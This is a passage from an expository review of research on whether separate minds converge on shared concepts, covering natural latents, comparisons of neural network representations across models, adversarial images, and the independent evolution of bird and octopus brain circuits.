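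*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen at random from that topic's two words, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. This makes four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each word. The table shows how many bits a clerk would fetch under three filing systems.

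| Words asked about | Entropy | Each word filed whole | Topic filed once, for all three words | Topic filed for words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second system matches the entropy every time. The third has the right concept under the wrong label, so word 1 needs its own copy of the topic. The clerk therefore retrieves the topic twice whenever a question involves word 1 and either of the other words.

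*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives a more realistic example with 36 points on a plane. The points form four clusters of the same shape, and the clusters form two groups. Many models could generate such data equally well. One generates the points in order, basing each on all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on the whole set but very poorly on the last point alone, because reconstructing that point requires the random inputs for the other 35. Another feeds a single block of random numbers through a neural network, so answering any question about any point requires the whole block. A third has separate latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the common shape, and it scores much better on most subsets. Even this model isn't perfect, because a single point shows only roughly where the centre of its cluster is.

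Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same observables must correspond. For any label, the latent with that label and all the broader latents above it form a pool, and the pool in each system determines the corresponding pool in the other. Individual latents need not match, because two systems can divide the same information differently among the levels. When the scores are only nearly perfect, some information may leak into neighbouring concepts, and the guarantee becomes looser and more complicated.

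Natural latents are a special case of condensation. Suppose we label a natural latent Λ with all the observables, store each observable in full under its own label, and leave every other label empty. The score for a subset is then the entropy of Λ plus the entropy of each observable in the subset given Λ. By mediation, this sum equals the joint entropy of Λ and the subset. By redundancy, Λ adds no entropy to the subset, so the score equals the subset's own entropy and the condensation is perfect. Because no label is broader than the one that lists every observable, Eisenstat's theorem implies that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, as Wentworth and Lorell had shown.

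The shortfalls match up in a similar way. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) splits any excess in the score into two parts: dependence among the latents that the hierarchy of labels does not explain, and uncertainty about the latents that remains after we see the observables. These are closely related to failures of mediation and redundancy.

Demski notes that sometimes no good condensation exists, not even an approximate one. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin and a third person writes down whether the results match. Any two of these facts determine the third, so the three contain only two bits of information in total. But any two of them are independent of each other. A latent that we could recover from either of two independent facts would have to be constant, so there is no information to file under a shared label. Filing the three facts separately takes three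 bits. For the same reason, no natural latent exists over all three.

Demski also finds it artificial that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, but the results depend on this rule. The theory ignores how much computation the clerk's thinking takes. That is a serious omission in an account of why minds converge, since the need to save computation was one of the main reasons to expect convergence.

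### What the agents must already agree on

Both theories require Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that nearly identical predictions can still lead to very different latents. In one example, a cable carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that it copies them faithfully, and Bob is almost certain that it outputs only noise, but each allows one chance in 2^50 that the other is right. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

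This matters less for agents that keep learning from the same evidence. If the cable works, about 60 matching bits would convince Bob, and if it doesn't, the first mismatch would convince Alice. But two civilizations that never meet can't exchange evidence, and they may have no shared experience that would settle such a question.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Eisenstat calls these "given variables" instead, partly because dividing experience into variables already imposes some concepts on it. Kirchner's experiments show how much this choice matters. They looked for shared concepts in the internal activity of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and treated each word position as an observable. In 50,000 openings of children's stories, the best method found features that saved bits, including one that responded to "once upon a time there was a". In random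 12-token passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits compared with storing each token whole.

Kirchner leaves open the possibility that web text has shared concepts. Word positions are a poor way to divide a random passage, because nothing in particular tends to happen at, say, the third position. Phrases or clauses might work better. Kirchner also had not tested the main theorem, which would require checking whether two separately derived sets of features agree when both score well.

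Even complete agreement on the observables would not determine which concepts a particular learner ends up with. Another commenter under *The Plan* points out that networks learn by small local improvements. If a solution has a thousand parts and none helps until all are in place, a network has to find the whole arrangement by chance, which takes exponentially longer as the number of parts grows. Learning is far quicker if each part helps a little by itself. So of two learners in the same world, with the same ideal concepts available, only one might ever reach those concepts. Wentworth lists related gaps in natural latents, which specify what information has to pass between parts of the world but not how a mind would represent it or what laws connect the variables.

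### Different senses and different goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are similar to each other. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue". Even two systems with the same camera may form different concepts if their goals differ.

The essay illustrates the second point with a game on a grid of 36 pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it between black and white. One player scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a white border and a black square in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second will form "border" and "middle". A player with unlimited memory might form none of these, since it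 could store a separate instruction for each pixel. The essay concludes that convergence requires similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. A hypothesis with that many conditions comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

In reply, Wentworth accepted only one of the conditions, that the agents must live in mostly the same environment. If capable agents with different goals or constraints failed to converge, Wentworth would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. Wentworth argued that agents with different senses only need more ability before they converge. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. On this reading, the hypothesis also applies only to agents whose goals reward general-purpose ability and who achieve it, so it does not cover the pixel players, which each have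 one narrow task.

Wentworth agrees that an agent can do without natural abstractions. It can simulate everything in detail, which takes an enormous amount of computation, or it can use concepts that don't fit the world and make mistakes. To reason both efficiently and correctly, it has to use natural abstractions. Weaker agents may each use a different selection, but Wentworth expects them to draw from the same discrete set, with no continuum of concepts in between. This makes the hypothesis testable, though finding many intermediate concepts in capable agents would be clearer evidence against it than finding that a simple agent lacks a few natural abstractions.

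The gas example supports Wentworth. An agent that cares only about where one particular molecule will be in a minute still can't do better than a forecast based on the few quantities that stay constant, because collisions erase all other useful information. Its unusual goal doesn't change which summaries are useful. The pixel grid is different, because its border is special only to an agent that wants it white.

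Another commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. The first player would then have to predict the second, whose moves depend on the border, and so would learn the concept "border". This works because the second player becomes part of the first player's environment, so it doesn't help with civilizations that have never met. The essay raises a similar objection about honeybees. People can understand the dance that tells other bees where to find food, but it took years of study by people who wanted to understand bees, so the example doesn't show that other minds would form the concept unprompted, only that they can learn it.

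The two sides are partly defending different claims. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that a natural latent is available to anyone who models the same observables well, and the infrared example suggests that capable minds can extend their senses to detect more of those observables. For isolated civilizations to converge, each must also have a reason to develop the same concepts independently. They probably would have a reason to develop concepts of energy and distance, because almost any goal that involves moving matter requires them. The same commenter notes that human cultures have measured length in yards, cubits and stadia, and expects that a rerun of cultural evolution would produce new units but the same idea of distance. Civilizations are much less likely to converge on concepts that depend on a species' own instincts, as justice may.

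A colleague of the essay's author suggested a way to make the disagreement precise. Small changes in an agent's goals might change its concepts only slightly, and only exponentially different goals might change them a lot. Whether a concept is natural would then be a matter of degree, and one could ask how different two civilizations' goals would have to be before their concepts stopped matching. The author found this promising but knew of no attempt to work it out.

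## How far separately trained neural networks agree

Researchers can compare neural networks that different teams built for different purposes, though they can't change a civilization's goals to see whether its concepts change too. Many of the networks compared below share neither data nor design, unlike those in Fu and colleagues' experiments, which shared both. Some have processed only images, and others only text.

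### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their data and training task. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Images and sentences are like different shadows of the same world, so a network that learns from either should represent that world in the same way. The hypothesis predicts that representations should grow more alike as models improve, even between vision and language.

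Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, much as fewer theories worked for Fu and colleagues' networks once they had to predict more systems. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, which should keep large ones from using their extra capacity to build elaborate representations of their own.

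They also work out an idealized case. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

Suppose a network measures the similarity of two observations by comparing how often they occur together with how often they would by coincidence. Suppose also that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events share an image or a sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the two matching sentences, so a network trained only on images learns the same similarities as one trained only on text.

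Real images and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". But they did find that images and language roughly match on colour. They counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in photographs, and separately examined how language models represent 20 colour words. Both methods roughly recovered the arrangement of colours that people perceive. However, engineers design cameras to record colours as human eyes see them, so the photographs already partly reflected human perception.

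### Counting shared neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the *k* other images that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then checked how many items were on both lists. The score, called mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average over all *n* items:

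overlap = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*.

Here N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the lists of neighbours of item *i* in models A and B, and the vertical bars count the items that appear on both lists. A score of 1 means the two lists are identical for every item.

The main alternative is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It takes a table for each network of how similar every item is to every other item, adjusts for the average similarity, and measures how closely the two tables match. CKA is a global score because it uses every pair of items, however unrelated. Huh and colleagues preferred neighbour overlap, partly because they thought it might not matter whether two models agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, and partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend. The second reason calls for some caution, since researchers who try several measures are more likely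 to find one that shows what they expect, though Huh and colleagues do report results for the others.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations, as measured by neighbour overlap, while the representations of weak models varied. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. But the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

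### What survives the correction for chance

Larger models might also look more alike because, as Gröger and colleagues showed, wide and deep networks can get high similarity scores by chance. Width has a negligible effect on neighbour overlap but affects CKA much more. When they repeated the vision–language experiment, some models had about eight times as many values in each pattern as there were items. Searching *M* pairs of layers for the best match can raise the score by an amount proportional to √(log *M*), which grows slowly but still favours deeper models.

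The shuffling correction uses a threshold *τ* that only 5 percent of the scores for shuffled pairs of images and captions exceed. It converts a raw score *s* to (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*), so a perfect match still scores 1, and sets any score below the threshold to zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, and propose instead an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that as networks improve, their representations increasingly match in which things are close to which others. The researchers found no such match in the distances between neighbours.

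*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on how similar each pair of items is. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. For each network, all 1,024 items are connected by the 1,023 links with the shortest possible total length, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks share. All 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size, so the paper concludes that global structure converges too.

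This global score has much in common with neighbour overlap. The shortest network of cables always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and those connections make up at least half of the network's links, so it is unsurprising that the two scores rise and fall together almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

The finding about distances is more convincing. You and colleagues recalculated both scores, giving a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. If the lengths are *D*_A and *D*_B, the credit is exp(−|log *D*_A − log *D*_B|/*τ*), where *τ* now sets how strict the test is. The table shows how much of each original score remained.

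| *τ* | Credit if lengths differ by 10 percent | Neighbour overlap left | Cable score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test gets stricter, so the drop alone proves little. But the link between capability and agreement also weakened, at both the local and the global scale. As models become more capable, their agreement on which items are related grows much more than their agreement on exactly how closely those items are related.

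*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation for why networks can agree on which things are neighbours but differ on the distances between them. In the theory, each thing has a few attributes, and a network represents the thing by adding together one pattern for each attribute. A robin might be "bird" plus "small" plus "red". Things that share many attributes will then be neighbours in any network that has learned the attributes well, but distances can differ because each network gives the attributes its own weights. When the team extracted attribute-like features from real models, these often matched better across models than the original representations did. However, the theory assumes that every network finds the same attributes, so it is a better explanation of why distances differ than of why concepts match.

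### Neighbours in a larger crowd

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. If the collection contains just one other car, a vision model and a language model will probably both choose it as the closest match to a photograph of a car. With millions of items, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

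Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Back into Plato's Cave* to explain why agreement fell when they enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA dropped from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. These lower scores are still far above chance, but networks with the same representation would agree at every level of detail. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed much more, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

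The vision–language score stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, remaining at 1 percent of the total. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is also about 1 percent, so Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is actually agreement about broad categories. The same objection applies to the study by You and colleagues, which used the same 1,024 items.

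Short captions might lower the measured agreement between vision and language models, since they leave out most of what is in a picture. To check, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Longer captions improved agreement, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares how the models rank all pairs of items by similarity, vision and language models then agreed only 51 to 58 percent as well as good vision models agreed with each other. On CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, the figure was 83 to 92 percent. Language models agreed closely with one another about fine detail, as did vision models, but the two groups organized that detail differently.

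The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including many released after the original study. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models were no more similar to the vision model DINOv2 than earlier ones were. When they measured ability by text prediction or common sense, the trend partly continued. The study did not improve the vision models along with the language models, so the trend might still resume with better vision models.

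### Translation without a dictionary

Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that if two networks arrange their representations in the same shape, it should be possible to translate between them without being told which items correspond. Text-embedding models turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In 2025, Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec, which learns to translate between such models without seeing any text encoded by both.

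The translator relies partly on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating a list from model A's format into model B's and back should recover the original. That isn't enough, because a code that scrambles every list and then unscrambles it would also pass. The translated lists must also be distributed like those model B normally produces. Together, these requirements identify the right translation only if the two models already arrange texts in similar shapes.

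Koepke and colleagues include vec2vec among several results that people often take as evidence of convergence. They object that these results come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic collections of images and text. Vec2vec translates only from text to text, and their finding that models of the same kind agree well would lead us to expect its success. That success is strong evidence that the meanings of human texts have a structure that different networks can recover, but much weaker evidence about learners that have never encountered human texts.

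### Do networks use what they share?

Two networks could contain the same information and use it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models from eight families and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether that model would answer a problem correctly. When they applied the probe to a different model, it was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome and 55 percent for the baseline with shuffled labels.

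Usama and Chang then erased the part of the activity that the probe relied on and checked whether the models' answers changed. Only 1.5 percent did, but this test covered only the five problems that all 14 main models had solved. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5 percent of answers changed. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it.

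The probe was only about three percentage points better than guessing the common outcome. It may also have detected something like confidence, and a person who lost all sense of how sure they were might still give the same answers. Erasing this signal therefore shows little about whether models use the other information they share, such as what a problem is about.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) provide evidence that networks do use some shared structure in similar ways. For each word, they calculated the change to a model's internal activity that would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word. They compared how these changes are arranged in 23 language models. On a version of CKA corrected for chance, average similarity between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.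 When they shuffled the words, the similarity was 0.002.

They also used one model to control another. They found the rotation that best lined up the two models' arrangements for some words, then tested it on words they had left out. The rotation kept 92 percent of the steering effect of the best linear map, which could also stretch and skew the arrangement. In one demonstration, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the activity of a vision–language model processing a photograph of a dog. The second model then answered "elephant". Steering can work without an exact match, so this doesn't contradict You and colleagues' finding about distances.

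Because the vision–language model had learned from images paired with text, Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed text. The rotated change for a word raised the score of the matching category above almost all others, and the method also worked in the opposite direction. People still influenced what these classifiers learned, though, because they were trained to sort images into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named.

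Interventions like these also help determine what a pattern of activity represents, which similarity scores cannot do. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this problem with an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern might mean "dog", in which case the response to the horse is a mistake, or it might mean "dog or horse in poor light". Even an exact match between two networks' patterns would not settle which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren argue that we also need to know what the rest of the system does with a pattern, and how the pattern contributes to the system's successes and failures.

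### Images that only machines misread

A faint pattern added to a photograph can fool the image classifiers that Kulveit discusses, much as in Fodor's horse example. Researchers call such images adversarial. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) also describes a second kind, nonsense patterns that a classifier classifies as a familiar object.

Zhou and Firestone questioned whether people and machines diverge on adversarial images, and argued that people can often work out how a machine will classify them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports a reanalysis of their data and new experiments. According to the editors' summary, it found that people and networks agree only weakly. People can also guess a machine's answer without sharing its concept, just as someone can learn which mushrooms a colleague tends to misidentify without making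 the same mistakes.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution classifiers, which Kulveit cites, are partly modeled on the small, constant movements of the human eye. A comment under *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* explains that the network classifies copies of each image that are noisy as well as reduced in resolution. Shrinking an image removes most of a faint pattern of altered pixels, which helps to explain why only changes that people also notice can fool these classifiers. Another commenter says a related technique forces the network to use an image's overall structure, so that attacks no longer look like textured noise.

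Defenders of natural abstractions could reply to Kulveit that this design imitates a condition most seeing animals face. An animal walking towards an elephant sees it at many sizes and through varying amounts of haze, and needs to recognize it throughout. Aliens that move and see would need to do the same. If that is what matters, ordinary classifiers are the exception because they learn from still photographs, and a human-like concept of an elephant may be common among mobile creatures with eyes. The experiment fits both views. But it shows that two systems can agree closely on typical images and still differ greatly, and nearly all the similarity scores above come from typical images.

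### How independent are the networks?

Language models and vision models may agree about broad categories because both learned them from humans. Sighted people wrote most of the text. They named the objects they could see, grouped them by how they look and what they are for, and described scenes from the height of a human head. People also took most of the photographs, usually of things they found interesting. The agreement between vision and language is supposed to be the strongest evidence for the Platonic hypothesis because images and text seem like separate sources, so a shared human origin would weaken that evidence.

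Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones, a sign that agreement depends on the data. They attribute the difference to statistical noise, which shrinks as examples accumulate, so the networks could still be converging on something real. But how often a word appears reflects what people like to write about. Another species would write about other things, so its networks might be most precise about concepts that ours barely learn.

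The designs are not independent either, since most current models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Usama and Chang compared trained language models with untrained versions of the same designs, which had random connections. The untrained networks were more alike than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. They did not correct CKA for chance, but neighbour overlap, which chance affects much less, showed the same pattern (0.592 compared with 0.435). Some of the similarity between language models therefore comes from their shared design, and training can reduce that similarity.

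Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen in simulated environments, such as a maze or a table with a block to push, varying the pretrained vision model that processed each network's images. Networks whose vision models were transformers generally became more alike during training, even when the vision models had learned in quite different ways. The network that used ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters, remained different from the others. It also succeeded at pushing the block only 26 percent of the time, while the others succeeded at least 68 percent of the time. Its difference may therefore reflect a lack of ability as much as its design, which would fit Huh and colleagues' observation that weak models vary.

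Huh and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and favour designs that run well on available computer chips, so networks could converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Their argument also applies only to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a system that does one narrow job may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with the rest of reality.

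Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's world consists of heat gradients, and a bat's consists of echoes. Wentworth expects such differences to matter less as minds become more capable. A fairer test would be to train one network on echoes or heat, with no captions or human categories, and compare it with networks trained on photographs of the same places. If they became more alike as they improved, even when tested on large collections and unusual inputs, shared human data would no longer adequately explain the similarity.

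## Abilities and brain circuits that evolved more than once

Crows and octopuses are better evidence about independent minds than most pairs of neural networks, because they have never learned from human writing and nobody designed their brains to work like ours. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago and resembled a lizard. Cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, have evolved separately from vertebrates for more than 500 million years.

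### Self-control, planning and memory

Experimenters test inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, by putting food in a tube that is open at both ends. The animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube. It then gets a transparent one and has to go round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues used this test and another to compare 36 species. Great apes were among the best performers, and species with larger brains generally did better, but few of the species were birds. When Can Kabadayi and colleagues tried the tube on three members of the crow family in 2016, ravens went to the opening on every trial, jackdaws on 97 percent and New Caledonian crows on 92 percent. Great apes do about as well. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate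 Animals* that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

An animal may pass the tube test simply because it has learned from other transparent surfaces that it can't reach through them. Failure can also be misleading. In MacLean's other test, an animal repeatedly finds food in one place, then watches a person move it to another, and has to avoid searching the first place again. New Caledonian crows did better after Sarah Jelbert and colleagues trained them to follow food moved by a human hand, so some birds may have failed because they lost track of the hand. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) describes experiments with a version of this test for human babies, in which a baby who fails while sitting can pass while standing, or with weights on its arms.

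Tests of planning often follow the psychologist Endel Tulving's "spoon test". Pendleton and Clayton (2026) explain in *Time in mind* that this test requires an individual to recall a past episode, imagine a future one, and prepare now for a need that will arise somewhere else. In 2017 Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food with a stone. They took the box away, later offered each raven a tray holding the stone and several useless objects, and brought the box back after a further delay. The ravens picked the stone and used it about four times in five. They also did well with a token they could exchange for food, and in tests with a delay of 17 hours.

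Critics replied that the ravens may have chosen the stone because it had led to food many times and they had come to value it. Johan Lind showed in a 2018 simulation that ordinary associative learning, in which an animal comes to prefer whatever has preceded a reward, can produce choices like the ravens'. Markus Boeckle and colleagues tried to exclude this explanation with New Caledonian crows. They showed each crow one of two devices, offered it five objects five minutes later, and gave it access to the device ten minutes after that. The crows picked the right tool for the device they had seen and ignored a tool that had been useful with the other one. A published exchange with critics followed, and Barton and Barrett describe the question as still open.

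Source memory is remembering how one learned something, such as whether one saw it or only heard about it. In 2020 Christelle Jozet-Alves and colleagues gave cuttlefish a task in which the right choice depended on whether they had earlier seen an item or smelt it. The cuttlefish could tell the difference. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues taught 24 cuttlefish that one food became available again after a short delay, and that a food they liked better returned to a different place after three hours. To choose well, the cuttlefish had to remember what they had eaten, where, and how long ago. Those near the end of their two-year lives did as well as young ones.

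A cuttlefish might pass these tests without reliving anything. Seeing and smelling may leave different memory traces, and the animal may judge roughly how much time has passed by how much a memory has faded. Pendleton and Clayton define episodic memory as including a sense of re-experiencing the event, and nobody has found a way to detect that in an animal that can't describe it, so researchers use the term "episodic-like" memory. For a comparison of designs, whether a cuttlefish relives a meal matters less than its ability to store the place, the food and the time together and use them to choose.

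If a simpler explanation is right, and ravens and apes both succeed through associative learning, they may have inherited that ability from their common ancestor, in which case their success would not be an example of convergence. Behaviour alone can't show whether they did, so biologists have also looked at how the brains are built.

### The long argument over the bird brain

In mammals, complex cognition depends heavily on the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. It forms from the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. A bird's pallium has clusters of neurons where ours has layers. For much of the twentieth century, anatomists took this to mean that birds acted mostly by reflex.

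In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. In both, one group of neurons receives signals from the senses by way of the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. A second group combines those signals, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that they had not, because the main bird circuit, in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge, grows from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex does. Quanta Magazine reports that the two camps persisted for decades, one studying adult circuits and the other embryos.

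Two studies in *Science* in February 2025 combined the approaches. The first, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied chicks, mice and geckos. (Amniotes are mammals, birds and reptiles.) Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues injected embryos with a chemical that newly forming cells absorb, so they could later work out when each neuron had formed and where it ended up. Both bird structures in the table contain the three-step circuit.

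| Circuit | Part of the embryonic pallium | Which neurons form first |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neocortex | Dorsal (upper) | Output neurons |
| Chick dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral (lower) | Input neurons |
| Chick hyperpallium | Dorsal | No fixed order |
| Gecko dorsal cortex | Dorsal | Output neurons |
| Gecko dorsal ventricular ridge | Ventral | Input neurons |

The hyperpallium row is the most informative because the hyperpallium grows from the same region as the neocortex. If birds had inherited the mammalian circuit, it would most likely be there. In the mouse, a neuron's role depends largely on when it forms, but there is no such link in the hyperpallium. The gecko rows are based on only two or three embryos at each stage, too few for a statistical test.

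The team also recorded which genes were active in 3,123 chick neurons and 3,634 mouse neurons that had formed early. They pooled the cells and used a program to group them by similarity. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, fell into six groups, four of which came almost entirely from one species. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen signals, fell into four groups, each with cells from both species.

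Their simulations add a little support. Networks of randomly connected model neurons developed similar spontaneous activity whether they grew on the chick's timetable or the mouse's. In each species, the real timetable also scored higher on a measure of network structure than versions that swapped the timetables of the three stations. But that comparison is not a demanding test, because three timetables can be arranged in only six ways.

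The case for separate origins assumes that inherited circuits keep their way of developing. As evidence, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues cite the cerebellum, whose circuit forms in nearly the same order in every amniote they have examined. They also note that nobody has found the three-step circuit in amphibians. But an ancestor might have had the circuit, and its descendants might have changed how it develops. The team accepts that its methods can't definitively exclude this. Biologists have also long debated how many divisions the pallium has and which ones correspond across species, as the 2026 study *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* describes.

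### What birds inherited and what they invented

The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, led by Bastienne Zaremba, catalogued the cell types of the chicken pallium and compared them with those of mice and reptiles. Birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types with the other groups. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, have also changed little. Most other excitatory neurons have diverged, though some in a region called the mesopallium resemble neurons of the mammalian claustrum and of the deep layers of the neocortex.

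Similar cells could themselves have evolved independently. In her thesis, *Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, Zaremba (2025) infers that a cell type was inherited from a common ancestor when it appears consistently in mammals, birds and other reptiles, especially if it also grows from the same part of the embryo. A match that appears in only some groups, or between cells with different embryonic origins, suggests convergence.

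She found a clear example of the second kind within a single brain, the chicken's. Neurons of the hyperpallium and the nidopallium (part of the dorsal ventricular ridge) begin in different regions with different active genes, but grow more alike as the chick develops. This process is still incomplete two days before hatching, but by 15 days after hatching the two populations are very similar.

These results differ depending on whether we compare function, layout or cell type. Functionally, both groups process sensory information in comparable ways, but the experiments used young chickens, geckos and mice and did not measure planning or self-control. They show that the machinery for advanced processing could arise separately, but not whether ravens plan as apes do.

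The circuit's layout probably evolved more than once. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues speculate that it recurs because it is efficient and all these animals face the same physical limits. If so, it is a good candidate for a convergent feature, though only among animals that start with a pallium and a thalamus.

Birds and mammals seem to have evolved their brain circuits separately, but around inhibitory neurons that both inherited. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the team, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Those wings evolved separately, but both from an inherited forelimb, so neither the wings nor the circuits are a case of fully independent evolution. A third study, which Quanta Magazine describes, used deep learning to find stretches of DNA that help to control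 the development of these regions in chickens, mice and humans. The biologist Maria Tosches says there are limited ways to make an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates", but two independent civilizations would not share a vertebrate ancestry.

### The octopus

Cephalopod brains evolved from a mollusc's nervous system and are built very differently from vertebrate brains. *Cephalopod Brains* (Shigeno, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes an octopus brain with more than 30 lobes, formed from separate clusters of neurons that fused around the gullet. Most of the animal's neurons are outside the brain, in the arms, which can taste what they touch. An amputated arm keeps making complex exploratory movements.

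Our brains contain maps of the body, in which neighbouring patches of neurons control neighbouring parts. Researchers who stimulated the octopus's higher motor centres found no such map. A map may be less useful to an animal whose arms have no joints and can bend anywhere. Lower parts of the octopus's brain may contain partial maps, including one for the skin cells that change colour.

Some parts of the brain nevertheless resemble parts of vertebrate brains. The vertical lobe, a centre for learning and memory, has over 25 million neurons, more than half of all those in the upper part of the brain. Shigeno and colleagues report that researchers have long compared it with the memory-related regions of mammals. They also list striking resemblances between one lobe and the vertebrate cerebellum, and between the surface of the optic lobes and the deep retina of fish. These parallels are looser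 than that of the three-step circuit because they concern what a region does or how its tissue is arranged, and nobody has matched the regions neuron for neuron.

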